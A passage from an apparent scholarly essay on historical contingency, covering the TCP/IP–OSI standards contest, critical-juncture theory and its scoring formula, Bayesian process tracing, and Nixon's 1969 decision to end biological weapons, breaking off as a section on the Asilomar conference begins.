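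Partridge's dates seem more plausible. Crocker's customers had started to ask for help moving from OSI to TCP/IP, but people who bought TCP/IP software were hardly typical. In 1991 an estimated 78 per cent of the traffic on multinational companies' networks still used neither OSI nor TCP/IP. Olivier Crépin-Leblond, whose message appears in Nowicki's reply, demonstrated TCP/IP to firms in the City of London in 1993 and 1994, and most of them still called it unproven. These firms could have delayed the spread of TCP/IP, but by then they would have struggled to find another protocol that reached as many people.

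The ARPANET might have adopted OSI if ARPA had postponed the switch to TCP/IP from January 1983 to January 1986. Managers of large software projects often make such delays. By 1986, TP-4 and OSI's counterpart to IP were draft international standards, which companies normally considered ready to implement, and the National Research Council had judged them fit for military use. The Defense Department could have told ARPA to convert its computers directly to OSI, rather than to TCP/IP first and OSI later.

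OSI would still have needed several things to go well. If the department had a 50 per cent chance of choosing OSI, working software had a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time, NSF had a 70 per cent chance of following, and the rest of the world then had an 80 per cent chance of following too, OSI would have had a 14 per cent chance of winning this way. These figures are guesses, and fairly generous to OSI given how slowly its products appeared. A delay would more probably have led to a later victory for TCP/IP, or given DECnet a better chance.

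NSF's 1985 decision may have mattered more, because it covered a much larger group of universities while they were building their networks. Neither Russell nor Maathuis and Smit describe a close contest over it. NSF had already funded CSNET, a network for computer scientists that used TCP/IP, and OSI had little to offer that year. DECnet was a more practical alternative, but requiring it would have tied universities to one manufacturer.

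None of these decisions looks decisive alone, partly because each made the next one easier. They also all depended on long-term support from NSF and ARPA, which Landweber notes did not waver during the 1980s. If ARPA had lost interest in the late 1970s, there would have been no free Berkeley software, no converted ARPANET and no working protocol for NSF to require. As of 1977, the victory of TCP/IP was therefore fairly contingent, mainly on continued American funding.

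The purchasing rule for OSI, by contrast, had little effect, although it bound the whole federal government. It became compulsory only in August 1990, when TCP/IP was already far ahead. Governments can choose a standard, as the Defense Department and NSF did when they successfully required TCP/IP. But they were requiring software that already worked, while the Commerce Department hoped that its rule would bring OSI products into existence.

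### Lock-in after the victory

Maathuis and Smit doubt that users were locked in. They point out that the ARPANET abandoned NCP in 1983 even though its users had relied on it for years. They also note that SURFnet, the Dutch university network, began moving from the older X.25 standard to TCP/IP in 1992. But ARPA could order the change on its own network, and SURFnet's users wanted to reach an Internet that was already much larger. Neither case shows that people could easily leave the largest network once nobody controlled all of it.

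The later history of IP suggests that they could not. In 1996 the Internet's engineers defined a new version, IPv6, with far more addresses. Russell reports that it carried only about 1 per cent of Internet traffic in 2013.

IP might have been easier to replace earlier, and the replacement could have come from OSI. In 1992 the Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the technical work, recommended basing a new IP on an OSI protocol called CLNP. According to Russell, hundreds of engineers protested and replaced their leaders out of prejudice against OSI. Crocker, who then helped manage the engineers' work, says they objected because the board chose before they had finished comparing the options, and that CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning. If he is right, waiting could have put an OSI protocol at the centre of the Internet. The Internet had perhaps a few hundred thousand computers at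 the start of the 1990s, and converting them would have been much easier than converting the billions that came later.

### Security and open standards

An OSI victory would probably not have made networks much safer. The National Research Council found TCP and TP-4 roughly equivalent in security. ISO published a plan for securing the rest of OSI in 1989, and the US government invested heavily in it, so e-mail and directories might have had better protection from the start. But products were slow to include these features, and companies had already left out other parts of OSI to cut costs. They would have been tempted to leave out security too, which most customers valued less before businesses came to depend on the Internet. Some security weaknesses were therefore likely whichever side won, although the specific ones that emerged depended on TCP/IP.

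The way engineers set standards depended much more on which side won. At ISO, each proposal went through four formal stages, and national delegations had to agree. The Internet's engineers worked largely by e-mail, gave their documents away and often wrote a working program before they settled a standard. In 1992 one of them, David Clark, summed up their approach as "rough consensus and running code". *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006) examines the political meaning of that phrase. If OSI had won, ISO and the telephone companies' representatives would probably have kept control of the main standards.

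Accounts differ on whether the Internet's method was more open than OSI's. Russell argues in a 2014 book that OSI was in some ways more open because it had to satisfy many countries and companies, while TCP/IP's designers had one customer, the Defense Department. Crocker (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, answers that central funding did not mean central decisions, and that from about 1987 anyone could take part in the Internet's process. Both can be right, since Russell's point applies best to the 1970s, when ARPA chose the contractors, and Crocker's to the years after most of the basic design was complete.

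The Internet Engineering Task Force still differs from OSI in that it publishes its standards free of charge and lets anyone join the discussion. But Crocker says that most of its work now takes years, as OSI's did, and that its members pay less attention to minority objections than they once did.

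## Critical junctures and how to measure them

Participants in the contest between TCP/IP and OSI disagree about when TCP/IP won and which decision did most to settle it. Political scientists have similar disputes about the origins of constitutions, party systems and welfare states. Many of them look for a critical juncture, a short period in which actors' choices are much more likely to affect a lasting outcome than they are before or after. Capoccia and Kelemen proposed this definition because scholars had been using the term loosely. The period must be short compared with how long its effects last, so a decade could be a critical juncture for something observed a century later, but not for something observed the following year.

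They also doubt that politics works like Arthur's island, where a crowd of drivers settles on one side of the road by accident. In Paris, an official rule required traffic to keep right from 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French standard to Belgium, Switzerland, Poland and many parts of Spain and Italy. Someone studying a political juncture should therefore usually start with the few people who had the power to decide.

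### Critical for which outcome?

A period can be critical for one institution and leave others unaffected. Capoccia and Kelemen's main example is Germany in January 1933, which ended with Hitler's appointment as chancellor. They rely on the historian Henry Turner, who identified about a dozen people whose choices mattered that month and concluded that they were free to choose as they liked. Turner thought that a return to full democracy was no longer possible but that a military government still was, because the army could keep order, many officers were hostile to Hitler, and his party was losing votes. If Turner is right, January 1933 was a critical juncture for whether Germany became a Nazi dictatorship, but came too late to be one for whether it remained a democracy.

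Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, warn against confusing a critical juncture with the shock that precedes it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock, and any critical juncture lay in the changes to American law that followed. A shock may also lead to no critical juncture. Collier and Ruth Berins Collier studied how eight Latin American governments first brought trade unions into politics, and found that even the Great Depression did not contribute directly to this change.

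A tipping point in a slow process is not a critical juncture either. Suppose a river wears away its bank for fifty years until a house falls in. The fall is sudden, but the danger grew a little every year, and a wall built in the tenth year would have saved the house just as well as one built in the forty-ninth. There was no brief period when the owner's choices mattered much more than usual. A historian who studied only the last few months would miss most of the chances to act.

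### Near misses

A critical juncture does not have to end in change, because the definition depends on what people could have changed. If people seriously considered a change and narrowly rejected it, the period was a near miss. The 1946 talks on atomic energy hardly qualify, because Stalin was so unlikely to accept international control. The 1992 proposal to base a new Internet Protocol on an OSI protocol is a better candidate, if Crocker is right that it had a reasonable chance.

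Leaving out near misses can produce false lessons. Suppose scientists campaigned for regulation in 40 of 50 crises over new technologies, and governments passed new rules in 8 of those 40 and in 2 of the other 10. The campaigns made no difference, since governments passed rules in 20 per cent of crises with or without one. But a historian who studied only the ten crises that led to rules would find that scientists had campaigned in eight of them, and might conclude that campaigns work.

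Capoccia avoided this mistake in a study of Europe between the world wars by including democracies that survived a crisis as well as those that collapsed. Capoccia's *Critical Junctures* also describes a study of American presidents who took office when the established political order was weak. Some used the opportunity to build a new majority coalition, and others failed to.

Collier and Munck do not count near misses as critical junctures. They define a critical juncture as a major episode of institutional innovation that leaves an enduring legacy, and write, "no legacy, no critical juncture". The third question, whether the difference lasted, is therefore part of the definition, so scholars may have to wait decades before they can apply the term. Kenneth Roberts, for example, argued that the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s were a critical juncture for Latin American party systems,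 and two other contributors to Collier and Munck's symposium replied that it was too early to tell.

Their definition works well for explaining existing institutions, but it is less useful for finding out how often opportunities for change lead to change, because it excludes the opportunities that didn't.

### A score for critical junctures

Two historians may each make a good case that a different period was critical for the same outcome. To compare such claims, Capoccia and Kelemen suggest a score that combines how much the outcome's probability rose with how long the effects lasted:

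score = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) ÷ (1 − ln *P*₁) × ln(*T*₁ ÷ *T*₀)

*P*₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and *P*₁ is its probability afterwards. *T*₀ is how long the juncture lasted, and *T*₁ is how long its effects lasted. The natural logarithm, ln, grows ever more slowly as numbers get larger (ln 10 is about 2.3 and ln 100 about 4.6). Without the logarithm, almost any event in the distant past would get a high score.

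Dividing by 1 − ln *P*₁ gives more weight to junctures that left the outcome nearly certain. A rise in probability from 0.5 to 1 keeps its full value of 0.5, while an equal rise from 0.1 to 0.6 is reduced to 0.33.

Measuring from the lowest probability captures near misses. Suppose a democracy has a 0.95 chance of surviving, an attempted coup reduces this to 0.4, and the coup's failure restores it to 0.95. Comparing the probabilities before and after the attempt would show no change, but the rise from the lowest point is 0.55.

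Capoccia and Kelemen compare a decision that raises an outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.6 years in advance with one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 at the last moment. If the earlier juncture lasted a year and its effects lasted 20 years, its score is 0.5 ÷ 1.51 × 3.00, or about 0.99. If the later juncture lasted a month and its effects lasted 12 months, its score is 0.05 ÷ 1.05 × 2.48, or about 0.12.

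They offer the formula as an aid to thought and do not expect historians to calculate scores. Small changes in the guesses show why:

| Probability of the outcome | Length of juncture | Length of effects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.6 | 1 year | 20 years | 0.99 |
| From 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 year | 20 years | 0.53 |
| From 0.05 to 0.7 | 1 year | 20 years | 1.44 |
| From 0.1 to 0.6 | 1 month | 20 years | 1.81 |
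| From 0.1 to 0.6 | 4 years | 20 years | 0.53 |
| From 0.9 to 0.95 | 1 month | 12 months | 0.12 |
| From 0.85 to 0.95 | 1 month | 12 months | 0.24 |

Historians could easily differ by as much as the first three rows do, and their scores would then vary almost threefold. But even the lowest score for the earlier decision is more than twice the highest for the later one. The formula can therefore distinguish a major juncture from a minor one, but it cannot rank two that are close.

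It is also unclear what *T*₁ should measure. Capoccia and Kelemen define it as the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome, but in the German example they use the twelve years the Nazi regime lasted. If the chance of a consolidated Nazi regime rose from 0.3 to 0.8 in January 1933, a *T*₁ of twelve years gives a score of about 2.0. If the outcome is instead the completion of Hitler's takeover in August 1934, when he assumed the president's powers, *T*₁ is 18 months and the score is about 1.2.

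A decision can have a large effect and still score low. The vote in Congress after Pearl Harbor would score close to zero because the decision was hardly open. The formula does not separate how open a decision was from how large its effect was. It also does not distinguish choices from accidents. An earthquake that raised an outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.6 would score as highly as a decision that did so, although only the decision shows what people could have changed.

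### A treaty article and two court rulings

Capoccia and Kelemen apply the same reasoning, without numbers, to European law. The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community in 1958, included Article 177, which let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret Community law. A low-ranking German customs official had suggested the article, and the governments that accepted it did not foresee its impact. National courts sent the Court many cases, and its rulings helped turn a set of treaties into something close to a constitution.

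The rival candidate is a pair of Court rulings. The first, in 1963, held that people could rely on Community law directly in national courts, and the second, in 1964, held that Community law overrode conflicting national law. Capoccia and Kelemen agree that later European law could not have developed as it did without these doctrines, but they still consider Article 177 far more critical.

One of their reasons is that the doctrines were not accepted throughout the Community until 1979, so the juncture would have lasted sixteen years. This changes the score a great deal. If the effects run to 2007, when Capoccia and Kelemen published their article, a juncture of two years gives a time factor, ln(*T*₁ ÷ *T*₀), of about 3.1, and a juncture of sixteen years gives 0.56. But Article 177 also took years to change European law, as national judges gradually made more use of it. Capoccia and Kelemen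 count that slow growth as an effect of the article, but count the slow acceptance of the rulings as part of the juncture.

Their other reason is stronger. The Court wanted to extend European law and steadily received cases, so if it had not announced the doctrines in 1963 and 1964, it might well have done so soon afterwards. Its later opportunities were backup causes. Nobody has identified a similar backup for the customs official's suggestion, though negotiators who wanted the treaty interpreted uniformly might have thought of something like it.

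### Critical events

Other scholars study single events. García-Montoya and Mahoney (2023), in *Critical Event Analysis in Case Study Research*, define a critical event as one that was contingent and causally important for an outcome in a particular case. They measure contingency by imagining the ways the world could have gone and estimating the percentage in which the event does not happen.

An event's causal importance depends on how necessary and how sufficient it was for the outcome. To judge necessity, García-Montoya and Mahoney imagine the case without the event but otherwise the same, then look for the smallest further change that would still let the outcome happen. The larger that change, the more necessary the event was. To judge sufficiency, they keep the event and change the circumstances until the outcome no longer happens. If only large changes prevent it, the event was close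 to sufficient.

They express both measures as percentages. A critical event must score well above 50 per cent on at least one, and well above zero on both. The second requirement excludes trivial conditions, such as the presence of oxygen in a house that burns down. Oxygen is necessary for the fire but nowhere near sufficient. The same requirement excludes Lewis's letter of recommendation, which was far from sufficient for the deaths that depended on it.

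García-Montoya and Mahoney give necessity and sufficiency equal weight, which can mislead anyone asking whether an outcome would have differed. For example, the meeting whose rules had an 83 per cent chance of coming about without it was fully sufficient for them but, on a simple reading of the percentages, only 17 per cent necessary. It could therefore count as a critical event even though there would probably have been rules anyway. Necessity is the better guide to whether the outcome would have differed. Sufficiency matters more to someone who wants to repeat the event elsewhere, because it indicates how much the circumstances could vary without preventing the result.

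Contingency and importance combine in four ways:

| | Causally important | Not causally important |
|---|---|---|
| **Contingent** | A critical event, such as Hitler's appointment if Turner is right | Noise, such as the coin toss that named Portland, if the outcome is the growth of the port |
| **Not contingent** | A major cause that people expected, such as the American declaration of war in 1941 | Background, or one of many small steps in a gradual change |

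García-Montoya and Mahoney add that an important cause of a contingent outcome must itself be contingent. This is true of causes that are nearly sufficient, because if the cause was bound to happen, the outcome was too, but it is not true of causes that are mainly necessary. For example, an outsider with a 30 per cent chance may win an election that everyone expected to take place on a fixed date. The election was necessary for this contingent victory but was not itself contingent. Historians studying surprising outcomes should therefore look at scheduled and routine events as well as unexpected ones.

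### Earlier conditions

Some scholars think accounts of critical junctures exaggerate how freely people could decide. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons argue that differences between countries before a juncture, which they call "critical antecedents", shape the options people face and combine with their choices to produce the outcome. In the Latin American study, some governments brought unions into politics to control them, while others sought workers' support. Collier and Munck report that this split largely matched earlier differences in how firmly landowners controlled rural labour and how much they influenced the state.

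Slater and Simmons's view gains support if the earlier conditions alone are enough to predict what each country would do. Countries with similar conditions but different outcomes count against it. Capoccia cites Stathis Kalyvas's research on the parties that grew out of Catholic politics in nineteenth-century Europe. France had the conditions that seemed to favour such a party, but none emerged. Where the parties did form, they were an unintended result of the tactics that the Church and conservative politicians used against anticlerical liberals, and neither group had wanted them.

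Someone who attributes the outcome to earlier conditions could reply that France lacked some further condition. Any theory could be defended this way, so scholars should list the relevant conditions before they look at the outcomes. Dunning objects to assuming in advance that an outcome was open as much as to assuming that it was inevitable. This is a fair criticism of definitions that include contingency, because a scholar who has already called a period a critical juncture may not check whether anyone could have chosen differently.

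### Openings and what people do with them

In *What is a Critical Juncture?*, Soifer (2009) distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen constraints, from productive conditions, which produce a particular outcome while the constraints are loose. In Germany, the breakdown of parliamentary government was a permissive condition for Hitler's appointment as chancellor, and the bargaining among politicians in January 1933 was a productive one. The same bargaining would probably not have made Hitler chancellor without the breakdown. If the bargaining had not happened, the breakdown might have led to military rule.

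Historians can test the distinction by looking for cases where only one kind of condition was present. If people had pressed for the same change earlier, with similar skill and support, and failed, the loosening of constraints probably mattered. If constraints loosened elsewhere and nothing changed, something else was needed. Soifer calls the second case a crisis without change and does not count it as a critical juncture, but recommends comparing it with periods that did produce change. In practice, this comparison serves much the same purpose as Capoccia and Kelemen's near misses.

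The distinction also affects what people can learn from a success. A campaign that worked during a crisis may fail in calmer times even if its organisers do everything the same way.

### Gradual change

Kathleen Thelen and Wolfgang Streeck argue that institutions often change a great deal without any critical juncture. People may add new rules until these matter more than the original ones (layering), or reinterpret existing rules to serve new purposes (conversion). Both are possible because the groups that live under an institution keep competing to shape it. If an institution constantly changes in these ways, the details of its founding explain little about its present form.

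The British Reform Act of 1832, which reorganised parliamentary representation and extended the vote, shows how evidence can help decide between gradual change and a critical juncture. Bruce Morrison attributes the Act to pressure that had built up over a long time. Thomas Ertman replies that demand for reform had existed since the mid-eighteenth century but rose during economic distress and fell during national emergencies. He gives more weight to a few years of political struggle and to the personal choices of Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. A steady rise in demand would have supported Morrison. If demand rose and fell as Ertman describes, earlier peaks passed without reform, so something about the years around 1832 must have been different.

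A good case for gradual change needs evidence of many small steps in the same direction and no short period in which the available options suddenly widened. The case is stronger if the institution ended up doing something its founders did not intend. A good case for a critical juncture needs evidence that the options narrowed afterwards and that later changes stayed within limits set at the time. European law has features of both, since adopting Article 177 was a single decision but national courts' use of it grew gradually.

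### Whether the effects last

Founding decisions matter least where governments do not enforce their own rules. Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo point out that in much of the developing world, formal rules are often unstable or ignored. People who expect the next government to replace a rule have little reason to invest in skills or organisations that depend on it, so the rule remains easy to replace. The decision to pass a new law may then be highly contingent, but its effects disappear within a few years. But instability can itself persist. Collier and Munck suggest that the conflict over Peronism, the movement founded by Juan Perón, kept Argentine politics unstable in much the same way from the 1950s to the 1970s.

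A pattern may last for reasons other than the decision that began it. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe distinguished historical causes, whose effects sustain themselves after the cause has gone, from constant causes, which produce the same effect year after year. For example, Latin American workers in isolated mines and oilfields were often quick to strike. In countries that depended on exports of minerals and oil, frequent strikes might have been a legacy of how the government first dealt with unions, or they might have continued because many people still worked in these isolated places.

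What happens after the mines close can help distinguish the two explanations. If strikes become much rarer, the mines were probably a constant cause. If unions elsewhere in the country remain just as militant, the early political settlement is the more likely explanation, especially if neighbouring countries with similar mines but a different settlement had fewer strikes.

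## Process tracing: weighing the evidence in a single case

Process tracing means testing rival explanations of one case against evidence about the steps that led to the outcome. A researcher states the explanations, works out what each implies about drafts, meetings, votes and motives, and only then looks at the records. The order matters because people can make an explanation fit almost any document if they read the document first.

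The rival explanations need to be specific. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, imagine that detectives find a suspect's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. "Somebody else did it" covers both possibilities, so nobody can judge how likely detectives would be to find the glove if that explanation were true. Likewise, a historian has to say who might have decided differently and what they might have chosen.

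### Van Evera's four tests

Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test for weighing evidence. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney 2012) explains how they work.

In a hoop test, the evidence must be present if the hypothesis is true. The sociologist Theda Skocpol reasoned that strong peasant communities need some land and some freedom from landlords. Peasants in eastern Prussia had at most tiny plots, and landlords supervised them closely, so the hypothesis that their communities were strong fails. The same hypothesis about French peasants passed the test, but this did not prove it true.

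A hypothesis passes a smoking-gun test when there is evidence that could hardly exist unless the hypothesis were true. For example, hundreds of thousands of records describe Abraham Lincoln's life, so he must have existed. Failing the test does little to disprove a hypothesis, since many people of Lincoln's time left almost no records.

A straw-in-the-wind test makes a hypothesis slightly more or less likely. A doubly decisive test can both confirm a hypothesis and eliminate its rivals, as when a bank's camera records the robbers' faces.

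These tests differ in their likelihood ratios, meaning how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Under Bayes' rule, a researcher updates the odds on a hypothesis by multiplying them by this ratio. Suppose a historian starts with even odds that a decision was open, then finds a document that is four times as likely to exist if the decision was open as if it was settled. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. A historian who started at 1 to 9 would move to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. The two would still disagree, but only because they started from different odds.

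The table shows typical figures for each test, starting from even odds.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Chance if the rival is true | Probability of the hypothesis if the evidence is found | Probability if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 98% | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
| Doubly decisive | 98% | 1% | 99% | 2% |

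Mahoney adds that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. If the evidence in the hoop test had only a 10 per cent chance of appearing under the rival, finding it would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 91 per cent. Fairfield and Charman would drop the four test names because evidence varies by degree. They point out that one published example of a smoking gun had a 20 per cent chance of appearing if the hypothesis was true and 5 per cent if it was false, a ratio of only four.

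Dunning defends describing a single past event as more or less likely, and points out that process tracing already relies on such descriptions. For example, Nina Tannenwald's study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in crises after 1945 mostly describes influences that made their use less likely. She writes "constrain" 21 times and "inhibit" 11 times.

### Signs that a decision was open

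If officials drafted an option and later rejected it, they could probably have adopted it. But officials also draft options they don't intend to choose, sometimes to make their favourite look moderate. An order that was ready to sign is therefore better evidence that an option could have been adopted than a paragraph in a list of alternatives.

A change of mind is also useful evidence, especially if the person had the final say. George Pegram's reversal over publishing Fermi's results is an example. Forecasts made at the time are useful because hindsight bias cannot affect them. Private forecasts are usually more reliable than public ones, since campaigners often predict victory to attract support.

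A narrow vote suggests that a few people could have changed the decision, but the margin may be narrow only because party leaders who were sure of winning let some members vote against them. A decision may also have been open despite a unanimous vote, if the doubters gave in once they had lost the argument.

Even if a vote could have gone either way, the decision may not have mattered, because a backup cause may have led to the same outcome. Suppose a national committee adopts a laboratory safety rule by five votes to four while the agency that funds most of the laboratories is preparing the same rule. The evidence of this backup cause is in the agency's files, not the committee's minutes. For the same reason, a historian of Asilomar has to look at what the National Institutes of Health was already doing.

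### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. He kept chemical weapons for retaliation.

The documents in Wampler (2001), *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, show how the decision developed. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the review in May. A panel of presidential science advisers recommended giving up biological weapons, and Nixon's chief science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged Kissinger in October to finish the review quickly. Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a former colleague of Kissinger, also gave him studies arguing that the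 weapons were risky and of little use.

Nixon's choice may have depended on a few advisers and scientists, or the weapons' low military value may have already settled it. If low value settled it, we would expect the armed forces to have had little interest in keeping the weapons, and separate agencies to have reached the same conclusion independently. If advisers and scientists made the difference, we would expect to find serious arguments for keeping some of the weapons, and an influential person who could plausibly have accepted those arguments.

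A third possibility is that Nixon mainly wanted to quieten his critics. He certainly wanted credit. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it. But much of the criticism concerned the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which Nixon continued. Politics may explain why he wanted to give something up, but not why he chose biological weapons.

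*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) reprints the memo Kissinger sent Nixon on 17 November. The memo set out four options, from keeping a full arsenal to purely defensive research, and reported that "all agencies, except the Joint Chiefs" (the heads of the armed services) supported defensive research. Opponents of the weapons argued that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack and that the effects of biological weapons were uncertain. The agencies' agreement supports the low-value explanation, but they did not all reach their views independently, since State Department staff had advised their secretary to support Laird's position.

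Laird seems to have made up his mind months before the review was complete. In the summer of 1969, he told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" because it combined chemical warfare with what he called biological research, according to a summary in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Nixon's formal decision, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), abolished the term and renamed the biological side "The Biological Research Program". The memorandum would be unlikely to contain Laird's distinction if he had played no part in the decision. Nixon had "rebuffed the generals' argument", as Time's *Defense* reported, but Laird, the generals' civilian chief, had been on Nixon's side.

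There were also serious arguments for keeping some weapons. The options paper that Mauroni reprints suggested that agents that made people ill but usually didn't kill them could help troops prepare a landing or capture an area with fewer deaths. If the United States closed its production plants, it would need two or three years to make useful quantities again. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* adds that the programme had reached fruition after 25 years. All this counts against the view that the weapons were obviously useless.

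Low military value also doesn't explain why the programme ended when it did. The United States had a vast nuclear arsenal throughout the 1960s, and thousands of scientists had petitioned Johnson about chemical and biological weapons, yet the programme continued. In October 1969 National Security Council staff wrote that there was "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on the subject. The programme may have survived because no president had seriously reconsidered it. If so, Laird's request for a review was a major step towards ending it.

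Meselson was probably easier to replace than Laird. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) recounts that Meselson and Kissinger ran into each other at an airport. The meeting was luck, but the two men already knew each other, and the science advisers gave much the same advice. But if Laird had agreed with the Joint Chiefs, Nixon would have faced a united Defense Department, and the State Department could not have endorsed both the Pentagon's position and the end of the programme.

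Nixon could therefore fairly easily have kept a small stock of incapacitating agents. He was less likely to keep the lethal ones, because the main argument for them was deterrence, which nuclear weapons already provided.

### What would have followed

Without Nixon's decision, restrictions passed by Congress would still have made the programme harder to run, though they did not amount to a ban. A law approved six days before his announcement, and amended in 1970, restricted the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of biological agents, according to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970).

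Keeping even a few incapacitating weapons could have made a large difference abroad. Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons in July 1969. Kissinger warned in his memo that the United States could support it only if American work was purely defensive, and would otherwise have to oppose it or seek major changes. The Biological Weapons Convention followed, opening for signature in 1972. Without Nixon's decision, it would probably have come later or been weaker.

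Whether the difference lasted depends on how the outcome is described. Nixon's decision had a lasting effect on American weapons. The United States destroyed its military stockpile within about three years, although the Central Intelligence Agency secretly kept a small store of agents, including 100 grams of anthrax. But the decision did not end the threat from Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The decision may not even have reassured Soviet officials, who, Wampler notes, suspected that the Americans had never really stopped.

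The American response to Sverdlovsk is also evidence about the value of biological weapons. Jimmy Carter's administration raised the accident with Moscow, and Ronald Reagan later persuaded Congress to resume making chemical weapons, but no American government is known to have resumed making biological ones. One reason may be that the Biological Weapons Convention banned them, while no treaty yet banned possessing chemical weapons. Another may be that the armed forces did not miss biological weapons much. In that case, their low value was a constant cause, and a later president might well have ended the programme if Nixon had kept it.

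### The case for using numbers

Fairfield and Charman show how to combine evidence explicitly, using Fairfield's research on a tax subsidy in Chile that mainly benefited the rich. The right-wing opposition had long protected the subsidy but agreed to abolish it in 2005. Fairfield argues that the opposition agreed because the president had publicly challenged it to support the reform during an election campaign in which inequality was a major issue. One rival explanation is that Chile's party system encouraged consensus. Another is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose than before.

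People in the governing coalition said they had considered abolishing the subsidy several times before, but had always given up because the right resisted. This would be very surprising if the party system explained the reform, because the party system had not changed. Fairfield and Charman judge this evidence 1,000 times as likely under Fairfield's explanation as under the party-system explanation, but only twice as likely as under the explanation about wealthy supporters.

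The former president and a finance ministry official also said that the challenge had forced the opposition to agree. Fairfield and Charman judge these statements ten times as likely under Fairfield's explanation as under either rival, which raises the combined ratios to 10,000 and 20. If all three explanations started out equally likely, Fairfield's would now have a probability of about 95 per cent.

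They recommend measuring evidence in decibels, as engineers measure sound. Each tenfold increase in the likelihood ratio adds 10 decibels, so a ratio of 1,000 is 30 decibels, which they suggest treating as decisive. They expect this scale to make judgments more consistent, partly because people's perception of loudness is also roughly logarithmic.

In 2015, the political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs proposed a different Bayesian method that combines clues from single cases with statistics from many. It sorts cases by what would have happened with and without the supposed cause. In a "destined" case the outcome would have happened either way, while in a "beneficial" case it would have happened only with the cause. This is the distinction in the second of the three questions. Statistics from other cases can help set the starting odds for a single case. Fairfield and Charman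 find the method cumbersome for explaining one case in detail.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that the likelihoods are guesses. The table shows how much this matters in the Nixon case by giving two rough readings of the same evidence. Each ratio is the likelihood of the evidence if Nixon's choice depended on his advisers, divided by its likelihood if low military value had settled the choice.

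| Evidence | Reading that favours low value | Reading that favours advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Every agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed | 1/3, because the agencies judged separately | 1, because others followed Laird |
| Nixon kept chemical weapons | 1/2, because the armed forces valued them more | 1, because Laird also treated them differently |
| The programme had survived the 1960s | 1, because no president had reviewed it | 2, because low value alone had not ended it |
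| Officials listed uses for incapacitating agents | 1, because options papers always list some | 2, because the uses were real |
| **Combined** | **1/6** | **4** |

Starting from even odds, the probability that the decision depended on advisers is 14 per cent on one reading and 80 per cent on the other. Neither reading is absurd. Fairfield and Charman accept that nobody can set such probabilities objectively, and that the ends of a range are guesses too. They reply that stating the numbers shows where people disagree. Here, much of the disagreement is about whether the other agencies made up their own minds, and historians could investigate that.

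Pieces of evidence are also rarely independent. DuBridge's letter in October repeated the science panel's recommendation, so counting both as separate evidence of scientific opinion would be a mistake. If three agencies agree and each agreement has a ratio of 1/2, the combined ratio is 1/8 if they judged separately but still 1/2 if two of them copied the third. From even odds, the probability falls to 11 per cent in the first case and 33 per cent in the second. Fairfield and Charman recommend asking how surprising each new piece would be to someone who already knew the earlier ones. They admit that this can be extremely difficult.

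Archives are selective too. The US government released the main report of Nixon's review twice, in 1996 and 1997, with different passages removed each time. Historians can compare those versions, but not conversations that nobody recorded. A missing document is strong evidence against a hypothesis only if someone would probably have written, kept and released it.

Participants may also exaggerate their own importance. In Chile, the former president had an obvious reason to say that his challenge had worked. Fairfield and Charman take the fact that he said so as their evidence, and ask how likely he would have been to say it under each explanation. They trusted their informants enough to set the ratio of these likelihoods at ten. A sceptic who thought the former president and the official would have said the same whichever explanation was true would set it at one, and the probability of Fairfield's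 explanation would drop from 95 to 67 per cent.

The method also takes a lot of work. Fairfield and Charman's analysis of the Chilean reform is longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. They found that a day or two of intensive training was not enough to teach the method, and that people's reasoning may get worse before it improves. They expect the method to help little when the evidence clearly favours one explanation, and more when scholars disagree or need to decide what to look for next. For Nixon's decision, one of the most useful finds would be a record showing whether Laird considered keeping the incapacitating weapons.

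## What the Asilomar conference changed

Historians have much fuller records of the Asilomar conference than of Nixon's decision on biological weapons. The organisers taped the sessions, and interviewers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) questioned participants over the next few years. These records show how the scientists argued, but not what the National Institutes of Health (NIH) would have done without the conference.

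People credit the conference with preventing accidents, producing the rules for containing recombinant organisms, keeping Congress from passing a law, and giving later scientists a model for governing themselves. It could have done any one of these without the others.

### From one experiment to national rules

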